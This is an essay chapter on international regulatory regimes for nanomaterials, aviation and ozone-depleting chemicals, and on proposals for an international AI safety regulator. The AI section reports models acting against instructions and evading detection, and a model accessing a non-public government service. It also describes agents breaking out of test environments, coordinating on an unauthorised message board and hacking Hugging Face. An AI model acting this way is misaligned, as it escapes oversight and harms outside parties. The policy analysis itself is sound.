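Governments dealt with nanoparticles mainly by adapting their existing laws on chemicals, food and cosmetics. The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* calls the safety of nanomaterials the one issue on which a broad consensus seemed to be forming. Environmentalists worried about pollution, consumer groups about cancer, and businesses about losing the public's trust.

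The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, set up a working party on manufactured nanomaterials in 2006. Its members divided up the testing of common materials such as nanosilver and titanium dioxide, and published most of the results in 2015. In 2013 the OECD advised its members to regulate nanomaterials under their existing chemical laws, adapted where necessary. It has since written or revised methods for measuring particles and testing what happens when animals inhale them.

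Companies have a good reason to follow the OECD's test methods for nanomaterials, even though the methods were developed voluntarily. An older, binding OECD decision requires members to accept one another's safety data if the laboratories followed agreed methods and good practice. A company can therefore test a nanomaterial once and use the results in many countries.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) created a nanotechnology committee in 2005. Its standards cover vocabulary, measurement and safe handling. They are voluntary, but they help regulators and manufacturers be sure they are discussing the same material.

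The binding rules are national or European:

| Place | Main rule | Start |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Cosmetics must carry the word "nano" beside the relevant ingredients | 2013 |
| European Union | Companies registering a chemical must give specific information about its nanoscale forms | 2020 |
| France | Firms must report each year what nanomaterials they make, import or distribute, above 100 grams | 2013 |
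| United States | Firms had to report once what they knew about certain nanoscale chemicals, while new chemicals still go through normal review | 2017 |

Some of these rules followed disappointing voluntary reporting schemes. Britain asked companies to describe their nanomaterials in 2006 and received about a dozen submissions in two years. An American scheme that began in 2008 also missed most of the materials thought to be on the market. Firms had little reason to volunteer information that might alarm customers or help competitors, so this form of soft law worked much worse than shared test methods.

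National rules also produced disagreements that a convention might have reduced. In 2022 the European Union banned the food colouring titanium dioxide, which usually contains some nanoparticles, because its food-safety agency could not rule out damage to DNA. American regulators continued to allow it. The split has inconvenienced food companies, but it has been much less serious than the long trade dispute over genetically modified crops.

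### What a ban on nanotechnology would have stopped

Nobody built the machines Joy feared, so their absence is no evidence that codes and standards would have contained them. The record on particles is somewhat more informative, because millions of people have used products containing them without an obvious disaster. But asbestos took decades to make people ill, so this record is still incomplete.

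The nanotechnology case is good evidence against banning a field with a vague name. In 2006, within days of the launch of a German bathroom cleaner called "Magic Nano", dozens of people complained of breathing problems and several went to hospital. Campaigners called for a worldwide moratorium on nanotechnology. According to Marchant, Sylvester and Abbott, in *What Does the History of Technology Regulation Teach Us about Nano Oversight?* (2009), the German government then announced that the product contained no nanotechnology, and public concern quickly faded, though the customers' injuries were no less real. A moratorium would have stopped work on thousands of unrelated materials but would not have applied to the cleaner.

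Marchant and colleagues conclude that regulators should not treat a product as riskier just because of how it was made. That is reasonable as long as regulators remember that size can change what a substance does in the body. European chemical rules handle this fairly well because they require extra information about small particles without treating all of them as dangerous.

A broad research ban in the early 2000s could also have stopped work that later saved lives. The mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 reach human cells inside fatty particles about 100 nanometres across. Drafters could have exempted medical research, but they would have had to foresee which research would lead to medical uses.

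A treaty that banned only machines able to replicate in the wild would have avoided these costs. Like a ban on mirror bacteria, it would not have required any company to give up a product or any army to give up a weapon. Marchant and Sylvester advised governments to agree on any ban on nanotechnology weapons before the first country acquires them, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty has caused lasting resentment by letting five countries keep the nuclear weapons they already had.

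## Civil aviation and the ozone layer: two regimes that most states obey

Governments have had worldwide rules for airliners since the 1940s and for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer since the 1980s. The aviation rules are a safety regime, under which airlines may fly if they meet certain standards. The ozone rules are a prohibition regime, which phased out most uses of the chemicals. No international agency can fine a state under either regime. Both rely heavily on access to markets, because a country that ignores the rules can lose air routes or trade.

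### How aviation standards work

The Convention on International Civil Aviation, which 52 states signed in Chicago in 1944, gives each state control of the airspace above its territory. It also set up the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN agency with 193 members. ICAO writes standards for pilots, aircraft, airports and air traffic control, but it does not license anyone.

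Experts draft each standard and ask governments for comments. ICAO's council of 36 states can then adopt it by a two-thirds vote, and it takes effect unless a majority of all ICAO members object within a set period of at least three months. Governments that dislike a standard therefore have to organise to block it, whereas a new treaty takes effect only after enough of them ratify it.

National authorities apply the standards. Suppose a Kenyan airline wants to fly to Paris. The country responsible for the aircraft's design has already approved the model. Kenya certifies that the particular aircraft is fit to fly, licenses the pilots, and checks that the airline can train its crews and maintain its fleet. The captain needs at least 1,500 hours of flying experience. France must recognise the Kenyan certificates and licences if Kenya's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards.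 Without this rule, an airline that served forty countries might need forty sets of approvals.

A state that does not want to follow a standard can notify ICAO of the difference. The United States has a long list of such differences. This flexibility keeps countries in the system, but other states don't have to recognise certificates that fall below the minimum.

Mutual recognition can also spread one regulator's mistake to other countries. In 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed and killed 346 people after faulty sensor readings led the flight software to push their noses down. The American regulator had approved the model after leaving much of the checking to Boeing, and other countries had largely relied on that approval. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, and much of the world followed before the United States did.

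### Audits and the loss of routes

ICAO has run compulsory audits of national aviation authorities since 1999. Auditors work through several hundred questions, such as whether a country has enough inspectors and whether they have the legal power to ground an aircraft. A country's score is the percentage of applicable questions with satisfactory answers.

In ICAO's figures for 2025, states were on average weakest at fixing known safety problems, keeping enough qualified staff and carrying out regular inspections. Many governments seem to have adopted the aviation rules without hiring the people to enforce them, so most states obey the rules only in a loose sense.

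If auditors find an immediate danger that a government does not promptly correct, ICAO publishes a "significant safety concern". Other governments then decide how to respond. In early 2015 auditors found that Thailand had not properly checked its airlines before certifying them. Japan and South Korea refused new flights by Thai airlines, and the United States lowered its rating of the Thai regulator, which stopped Thai airlines from starting new services to the United States. Thailand created a new regulator and examined its airlines again. ICAO withdrew the warning in 2017, but the United States did not restore its rating until 2025.

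The European Union goes further and publishes a list of banned airlines, which sometimes includes every airline from a country. It can also suspend an airline's permission to fly to the EU. In 2020 Pakistan's aviation minister told parliament that almost a third of the country's pilots had dubious licences. The EU then kept Pakistan International Airlines out for more than four years.

Punishing a violator is less of a burden in aviation than under most treaties, because a government that bars an unsafe airline protects its own travellers and the people under the flight path. Barring the airline may also benefit the government's own airlines, which gives the penalised country a reason to suspect protectionism.

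The threat of losing international routes has little effect on a country that has few of them or has already lost them. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, dozens of countries closed their airspace to Russian aircraft. Russia then registered hundreds of leased foreign aircraft that were still registered abroad, although the Chicago Convention forbids dual registration. ICAO published a safety concern, but Russian airlines had already lost the Western routes that such a warning would normally put at risk. They kept flying at home and to friendly countries.

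### The accident record

ICAO's figures cover scheduled commercial flights by larger aeroplanes. The figures for 2023 and some for 2024 come from its earlier safety report, which ICAO (2025) summarised.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 66 | 95 | 85 |
| Accidents per million departures | 1.87 | 2.56 | 2.2 |
| Fatal accidents | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| Deaths | 72 | 296 | 387 |

Airlines carried nearly 5 billion passengers in 2025, and there were 387 deaths, about one for every 13 million passengers. The Flight Safety Foundation notes that 260 of the deaths resulted from the crash of an Air India Boeing 787 at Ahmedabad on 12 June.

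ICAO calls the fall in fatal accidents a significant achievement, but the numbers are too small to show much. There were 14 fatal accidents over the two years, and if the risk had been the same in both, four or fewer would have happened in 2025 about 9 per cent of the time by chance. The accident rate was still higher than in 2023. The airlines' trade association, IATA, counts accidents differently and found eight fatal accidents and 394 deaths in 2025, according to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*.

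The long-term trend is much clearer than these yearly changes. Flying is far safer per flight than in the 1970s, although much of the improvement came from better engines, navigation and cockpit warnings as well as from ICAO's rules.

### A timetable for ending production

The ozone layer is a region of the upper atmosphere that absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light, which can cause skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, could damage it. High in the atmosphere, ultraviolet light breaks CFCs apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone.

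In 1985 governments agreed the Vienna Convention, a framework convention of the kind Abbott and colleagues later wanted for nanotechnology. It set no limits on CFCs. British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica that year, and in 1987 governments added limits through the Montreal Protocol. At first the protocol required richer countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Its members soon tightened the timetable and added other chemicals.

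| Chemicals | Typical use | Richer countries | Poorer countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halons | Fire extinguishers | End by 1994 | End by 2010 |
| CFCs | Refrigerators, spray cans, foam | End by 1996 | End by 2010 |
| HCFCs, which do less damage | Temporary substitutes for CFCs | End by 2020, with a small allowance for repairs | End by 2030, with a small allowance for repairs |
| HFCs, which warm the climate but do not destroy ozone | Later substitutes | Cut by 85 per cent by 2036 | Cut by 80 or 85 per cent by the mid-2040s |

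The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) limits both production and consumption, using these definitions:

*Production = amount made − amount destroyed − amount used to make other chemicals*

*Consumption = production + imports − exports*

Suppose a country makes 100 tonnes of a CFC, destroys 5 and turns 30 into other chemicals. Its production counts as 65 tonnes. If it also imports 10 tonnes and exports 20, its consumption counts as 55 tonnes. Governments can calculate both figures from company and customs records, without tracking the use of each refrigerator or spray can.

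The protocol also allows exemptions for uses that its members agree are essential, meaning that they matter for health, safety or the functioning of society and have no practical alternative. Asthma inhalers were the main example. Members reviewed the requests regularly and stopped granting them once manufacturers had inhalers that worked without CFCs. The exemptions made the ban easier to accept than an absolute one, because governments could comply without depriving asthma patients of their inhalers.

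### Trade limits and money for poorer countries

A country that stayed out of the treaty could have attracted the factories that other countries were closing. The trade rules in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* prevented this. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting CFCs to them in 1993. They also had to restrict imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators, and discourage exports of the technology for making the chemicals.

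A country outside the ozone treaty can avoid the trade bans if it provides data showing that it obeys the limits and the members find that it does. The rules therefore penalise countries for using the chemicals rather than for refusing to sign.

Countries that stayed out of the ozone treaty risked losing export customers, whereas the big crop exporters that stayed out of the Cartagena Protocol kept theirs. South Korea, for example, which exported cars and refrigerators, joined the ozone treaty in 1992. The members also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent, but decided in 1993 that this was not feasible.

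With trade limits alone, poorer countries would have had to pay for a problem that richer ones had mostly caused. China and India held out for financial help, and in 1990 the members agreed to create a fund that pays the extra cost of switching to substitutes. Both countries joined soon afterwards. In November 2026 the members approved $695 million for 2027 to 2029, according to the Ozone Secretariat, though $335 million of this was left over from earlier years. The trade limits and the fund arrived at about the same time, so it is hard to say which did more to bring countries in.

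The treaty is also fairly lenient with members that miss a deadline. In 1995 Russia announced it could not stop making CFCs on time. The other members restricted its exports and asked for a plan, and foreign donors helped pay to close its factories. Russia ended production in 2000. Under a later amendment, a member that cannot stop making a chemical on time must stop exporting used and recycled supplies of it, except to have them destroyed.

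### Tightening the rules without a new treaty

Members can speed up the timetable for a chemical that the protocol already covers, and national parliaments don't have to ratify the change. A proposal must circulate for six months before the meeting that considers it. Members try to reach consensus, but they can decide by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the richer and the poorer countries. The decision binds all members, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the official notice. Members adopted one set of changes on 7 December 1995, and most of it came into force on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996).

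Adding a new group of chemicals takes longer because each country has to ratify the amendment. In 2016 the members agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to add HFCs. Ten years later, 173 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified the change, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

The fast procedure avoids the deadlock that consensus rules have caused in the nuclear and biological weapons treaties. States may have accepted it because it can change only the pace of a ban they have already agreed to. The double majority also keeps richer countries from imposing a timetable on poorer ones.

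### The recovery of the ozone layer

By late 2026 countries had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The gases stay in the air for decades, so the ozone layer recovers slowly. If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the 2022 scientific assessment, cited in the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The full text of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

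The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to progress. WMO (2026) reports that the 2025 hole was one of the weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, but NOAA (2026), the American atmospheric agency, attributes this to unusual weather and says recovery is still on track. It quotes the scientist Paul Newman, who estimates that the 2026 hole could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if the chemicals had still been at the peak they reached in 2000.

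A legal exemption now causes one of the larger delays in the ozone layer's recovery. The protocol does not limit chemicals that factories use as raw material, or feedstock, for other products. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) explain in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that negotiators had assumed only 0.5 per cent would leak. The leaks have mattered much more than expected and could delay full recovery by about seven years, according to Scientific Frontline's *Industrial chemicals delay recovery of the ozone layer* (2026).

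### The CFC-11 emissions

The Montreal Protocol has no inspectors like those of the chemical weapons treaty. Governments report their own figures, and scientists check the air. For a gas with no natural source, they can estimate the world's emissions with a simple sum:

*Emissions = amount destroyed naturally + change in the amount in the air*

Suppose the atmosphere holds 5 million tonnes of a gas and sunlight destroys 2 per cent of it a year, or 100,000 tonnes. If the total falls by only 40,000 tonnes in a year, emissions must have added 60,000 tonnes. Some of that may come from old refrigerators and foam, so scientists also have to estimate how fast these leak.

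In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported that CFC-11, a gas once common in insulating foam, was disappearing from the air more slowly than expected. Annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, after 2012. Governments had reported almost no production since 2006, and leaks from old foam could not easily explain the sudden increase, so the team concluded that someone was probably making the gas again.

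Scientists could not tell from the world total where the extra CFC-11 was coming from. In 2019 Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues compared peaks in CFC-11 measured at stations in South Korea and Japan with the path of the wind on those days. They traced at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise in emissions to eastern China, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Other stations were too far from most possible sources for the team to trace the rest.

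Air measurements could trace the emissions to a region but not to a factory. Meanwhile, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had approached Chinese foam companies, and eighteen admitted using CFC-11. Chinese authorities inspected factories, closed illegal plants and prosecuted offenders. Emissions fell sharply in 2019, in eastern China and worldwide. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Says Ozone Layer Slowly Healing, Hole to Mend by 2066* reports that the 2022 assessment confirmed the decline.

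The violation did little damage because it ended fairly quickly. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* calculates that the extra gas had very little effect up to that point. However, foam traps most of the CFC-11 used to make it, so the illegal factories might have made about six times as much as had escaped. If they had closed gradually over the next ten years, they would have delayed recovery by about two years. That is much less than the seven-year delay from feedstock use, which broke no rules.

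Scientists may find it harder to detect the next violation. The WMO warns that the ability to track the ozone layer's recovery is disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). At their November 2026 meeting, the protocol's members discussed new monitoring stations in poorly covered regions but could not agree on how to run them or on further measures against illegal trade.

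The same meeting discussed a similar discrepancy in emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas and an unwanted by-product of making one of the HCFCs. Measured emissions differ from those that countries report. Members asked scientists to analyse the gap further and encouraged governments to share data voluntarily. Detection helped with CFC-11 partly because the Chinese government was willing to act on it, and the protocol has no power to police factories itself if a government refuses.

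### Where the comparisons break down

Aviation became safe partly by learning from crashes. Investigators recover the flight recorders, work out the cause and publish recommendations, and regulators can then change designs or training everywhere. This process needs time and openness, and IATA complains that late investigations are holding up safety improvements. But society survives even the worst crash and can learn from it, and the 38 million flights in 2025 produced plenty of smaller failures to study. An engineered pandemic or a mirror bacterium might not allow a second attempt. Some proposals for AI follow the aviation model and would have an international body certify national regulators, but the value of an audit depends on the standards it applies, and aviation developed its standards through decades of accidents.

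Pilots and airlines also have unusually strong reasons to be careful, because crews risk their own lives and passengers avoid airlines that crash. By contrast, a laboratory that releases a germ may mostly harm people who have no connection to the laboratory.

It helped the ozone treaty that a fairly small number of companies made most of the CFCs. The largest, DuPont, made about a quarter of them. It had fought regulation but came to support international limits in 1986, when it could expect to sell substitutes. By contrast, hundreds of companies supply synthetic DNA, and nuclear-armed governments see no substitute for nuclear weapons.

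CFC-11 also stays in the air for about half a century and mixes through the whole atmosphere. A secret germ laboratory or a computer program may release nothing that a distant station could measure. Even with such a clear trace, about six years passed between the rise in CFC-11 emissions and their fall. That pace was acceptable for a harm that builds up over decades, but it would be far too slow for a weapon that someone could use within days.

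Denying market access would also be a weaker sanction. Aircraft have to land and refrigerators have to pass through customs, but a researcher can email a dangerous genetic sequence abroad. Governments could still restrict trade in physical goods such as DNA synthesisers, modified seeds and computer chips.

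## Artificial intelligence: proposals for an international safety regulator

Proposals for an international AI regulator cover frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, which only a few companies can afford to build. They concentrate on the companies that train models, the governments that supervise those companies, and the computer chips used for training, because customs officers can stop a shipment of chips but a company can send a trained model abroad in minutes.

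### What a regulator would do

A regulator would need standards for what a company must show before it trains or releases a model. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that those systems can be kept safe, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). As a binding rule, this would ban any system that lacked such evidence, and it would work like a moratorium if no company could produce it.

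Testers would then try to get the model to help grow a dangerous virus, for example, or break into a computer network. Yoshua Bengio, an AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the same meeting that some leading companies' systems had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection. A model that behaves well only while someone is watching could pass such tests, so a regulator would also need to know how models behave after release.

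Incident reports would help with that. In June 2026, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Australia's prime minister disclosed the breach on 23 September (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). Countries have no agreed definition of a serious AI incident, and no international body is responsible for collecting reports of them.

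An international body could leave most AI safety regulation to national regulators and only certify that they do it properly. It could also help poorer countries to use AI, because states gain little from joining a body that only restricts them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered peaceful nuclear technology for a similar reason.

In 2023 the legal researchers Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos reviewed existing proposals and sorted them into seven institutional models. By late 2026 governments had started on several of them, but not on worldwide enforcement.

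| Model | A comparable body | In AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | The UN's climate science panel | A UN scientific panel |
| Political consensus and norms | UN climate conferences | The UN's Global Dialogue |
| Coordination of national policy | The OECD's work on nanomaterials | A network of national AI institutes |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Nothing worldwide |
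| Emergency response | The World Health Organization's outbreak network | A planned US-China channel for incidents |
| Joint research | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Proposals |
| Sharing of benefits | Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poorer countries | A proposed UN fund |

### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by the political scientist Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes an enforcement body called the International AI Organization. It would certify countries, and each country would regulate its own companies. Members would refuse imports of goods that relied on AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips, and a country might have to adopt both restrictions to be certified.

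The plan borrows from the aviation audits described earlier and from the Financial Action Task Force, which publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering. Banks treat customers from those countries with more suspicion, so governments work hard to get off the lists.

Suppose a South Korean company wants to train a model that helps engineers design cars. International auditors, who never deal with the company itself, have already visited Seoul. They found that Korean law requires safety tests, and that the regulator has skilled staff and the power to stop a release, so Korea has its certificate.

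The company notifies the Korean regulator, trains the model and hands it over for testing. The testers find that it gives detailed help with making a nerve agent. The regulator holds up the release until the company has fixed the problem and the testers have found no such help in a second round of tests. The company then sells access to a German carmaker. Germany doesn't test the model again, because it only has to check that Korea's certificate is valid.

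A rival company trains a similar model in a country without a certificate. Germany must refuse that model and any cars designed with it, and the rival's country cannot buy advanced chips from members. Some years later, auditors discover that the Korean regulator has been approving models without testing them. If Korea loses its certificate, even Korean companies that followed every rule will lose their export markets, so they have good reason to demand a competent regulator before the auditors return.

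The import rule would be the hardest to apply, because nobody can tell by looking at a car which AI model helped to design it. The ozone treaty's members decided against a similar ban on circuit boards cleaned with CFCs because it was not feasible. An AI regulator would have to rely on company records and informers. That might work for large manufacturers, which have a lot to lose, but much less well for small software firms.

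The size of the uncertified country also matters. Members could shut out a small country with little harm to their own economies. But if the United States refused to take part, they would probably make an exception rather than bar the American software on which many of their own companies depend.

Trager and colleagues limited their proposal to civilian AI because governments would be very unlikely to let foreign auditors examine their military systems. This makes the scheme easier to join, but a government could train a dangerous model under a military label, and that model could later be used for civilian work.

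### Belfield's four institutions

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, links four institutions, each of which makes the others easier to enforce. Belfield expects them to grow in small steps over years or decades.

| Institution | Main job | First step | Later step |
|---|---|---|---|
| National regulators | Supervise companies that train frontier models | Companies give notice of large training runs | Regulators approve training and release |
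| International AI Agency | Harmonise and monitor the national rules | Test frontier models | Try out inspections of data centres |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Keep advanced chips from countries without certified rules | Register the chips | Use chip controls to back up the agency's safeguards |
| Allied project led by the United States | Train frontier models jointly with companies | Agree on a pilot | Absorb other projects and make agreements with adversaries |

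National rules would apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, or compute. Belfield uses a threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, about five times his figure for OpenAI's GPT-4. Regulators would prefer to judge a model by what it can do, but they often learn that only after it has been trained. A compute threshold lets them identify in advance which projects to examine, and it spares smaller companies from the rules.

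Belfield wants the threshold to rise over time, so that it always covers only a few frontier systems. But training methods are also improving, which reduces the compute needed for a given ability. If that compute halved every year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 3 × 10²⁴ in five years, far below even the present threshold. The rules would then miss models as dangerous as those they once covered. Belfield concedes that his scheme would be much less compelling if algorithms improved greatly or if companies could spread training over many sites.

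Access to chips is supposed to persuade companies and countries to take part. But by late 2026 the United States was using its chip controls to stay ahead of China. In November it tightened them again and restricted Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China had ordered few of the chips it was still allowed to buy because it was trying to build its own, though he thought it was probably many years behind. If China cannot get better chips by adopting safety rules, the controls give it no reason to adopt them, and they will no longer constrain it once it can make its own chips.

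The American basis for Belfield's proposal has also weakened. He started from an executive order that required companies to report large training runs, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Belfield argues that a joint project could be safer and more legitimate than a race between companies or single states. The United States would still lead it, and agreements with adversaries would come last. The Chinese government might see this as much like the Baruch Plan, under which the United States would have kept its bombs until the control system worked.

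### The "IAEA for AI" debate

In 2023, Altman and two OpenAI colleagues suggested a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and many others have done so since. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look for lessons in nuclear history, along with the main objections to the comparison.

One objection is that software is easy to copy and hard to detect. The theft of 8 kilograms of plutonium should show up in the owner's accounts, whereas copying a model leaves the original in place. Some companies also publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and no inspector can recall them once people have downloaded them.

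Supporters reply that inspectors can look for data centres instead. Belfield expected that the largest training run in 2030 might need 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses. He also pointed out that many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies. By comparison, the goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. In that respect, AI should be easier to control than nuclear technology.

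Counting chips is a good way to regulate training but does little to control finished models. Belfield himself reports that in 2024 no AI company's security was likely to stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees, let alone foreign spies, from stealing its models. An agency that counted every chip would still miss a stolen model running on legally bought hardware, so rules on guarding model weights would matter at least as much as inspections.

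Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is. Nobody after Hiroshima doubted what an atomic bomb could do, yet the Baruch Plan still failed. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz discusses, argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. They doubt that the major powers will agree on AI before sharing some idea of what a stable balance would look like. Governments could still agree on narrower dangers, much as the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the treaty while adding to their own arsenals.

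A third complaint is that the nuclear agency was slow and imperfect. Its board approved the Additional Protocol, which gave it the power to look for undeclared work, forty years after the agency was founded, while AI companies release new models every few months. A regulator founded now could ask for that power from the beginning, but governments gave it to the nuclear agency only after the agency had failed without it.

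Hatz thinks many critics misunderstand the purpose of comparing AI with nuclear technology. Even if AI does not resemble uranium, people can draw on the nuclear case for terms to describe rivalry between states, learn which methods will not work, and use the precedent to make ambitious ideas respectable enough to discuss. That is a fair defence of studying the history, but it doesn't show that an inspectorate would work. A government deciding whether to pay for one needs to know whether inspectors could detect violations.

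Hatz describes a model of technology races in which Stafford and colleagues found that investing in safety can raise the overall risk, because competitors feel able to deploy immature systems sooner. A regulator that helped companies make their models safer might therefore also have to limit how quickly they deployed them.

### Bodies that advise and bodies that can bind

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Its members assess evidence but do not tell governments what to do. It also publishes short briefs, including one in September 2026 on agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the brief describes how a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments in July. The agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face,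 an American company that hosts open AI models.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026, gives every country a chance to discuss the subject. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said that 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in a discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Including them makes any later agreement more legitimate, but the Dialogue cannot impose rules.

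The network of national AI institutes has more technical skill but fewer members. The United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore, the European Union and several others formed it in 2024, and its members have run joint tests of models. China is not a member. The network can agree on testing methods, but it cannot block a release or make a company submit a model.

The European Union can do more because its AI Act is binding law in 27 countries, and the European Commission can fine companies that break the rules for general-purpose models. The extra duties for the most powerful models normally begin at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Belfield's threshold. American and Chinese companies have to comply to sell in Europe, much as seed exporters have to obey an importing country's law, but the Act does not control what they train and use at home.

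The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation, opened an AI treaty for signature in 2024. The treaty is meant to be binding, but it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it creates no inspectorate for frontier models.

### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

The UN Security Council could in principle order every state to regulate AI, as it did for materials used in weapons of mass destruction. France, which held the presidency in September 2026, called the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France argued that AI spreads expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons, which would make AI a matter of international security.

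The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, asked governments to write common rules within the UN and set up a global mechanism for AI governance, Shang and Tan (2026) report for the Chinese state news agency in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said the public would get the full benefits of AI only with regulation. He promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and to seek a single set of global safety standards, according to Borenstein and Peltz (2026) in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*. The G20 includes both the United States and China, but its declarations are not legally binding.

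The United States rejected the idea. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "constrain it with new global governance structure". He said America wanted its allies and partners to share in the benefits, an offer that, unlike the nuclear bargain, came without new international restrictions.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for international cooperation that gives equal weight to development and security. Russia's delegate wanted each state to decide its own controls, and any dialogue to be between governments and based on consensus. In the biological weapons talks, a consensus rule had let a few governments delay all the others. The United States, Russia and China can also each veto a Security Council resolution, so the Council is unlikely to create a regulator soon.

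The company heads asked for more international action than the American government would accept. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that "labs in San Francisco alone" cannot make the most important decisions. He wanted common standards for measuring what models can do, quick reporting of incidents, and secure channels for warning governments about new threats.

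Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids states from developing such weapons by any method, so a new ban would add little unless it also placed duties on AI companies. Amodei also proposed measures that would change more: giving states the ability to assess frontier models and verify one another's commitments, common tests, and a system for reporting serious incidents.

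Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, wanted companies to publish complete records of their agents' actions. He thought the greatest danger was a gap in power between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else, so he called for wider use of open-source AI. His company's business depends on open models, and Altman's and Amodei's companies could likewise gain from expensive tests that smaller rivals cannot afford. Open models do spread power more widely, but a regulator cannot withdraw one that proves dangerous.

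### The US-China arrangement

Two days later, after a summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. The two governments described the deal in nearly the same words, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The main difference was that the White House called the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while China called it AI.

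Some commentators compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) points out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. Two months later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what either side should do after a warning. According to a summary in EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche fears that without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

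Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American laboratory and breaks into a Chinese power company. A quick phone call might persuade Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack. Chinese officials would be more likely to believe the caller if the two countries had already reported smaller incidents to each other.

Before Trump and Xi Jinping met again in November, Bessent said the talks would also cover sharing methods for testing AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nuclear history suggests that the two sides may have to limit themselves to simple methods. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whose research Hatz discusses, studied American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with Russia and China. He found that sharing complex technology requires close cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risks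 revealing secrets. A list of questions for checking whether a model helps with known poisons might be easy to share, but a method that requires access to the model's weights would not be.

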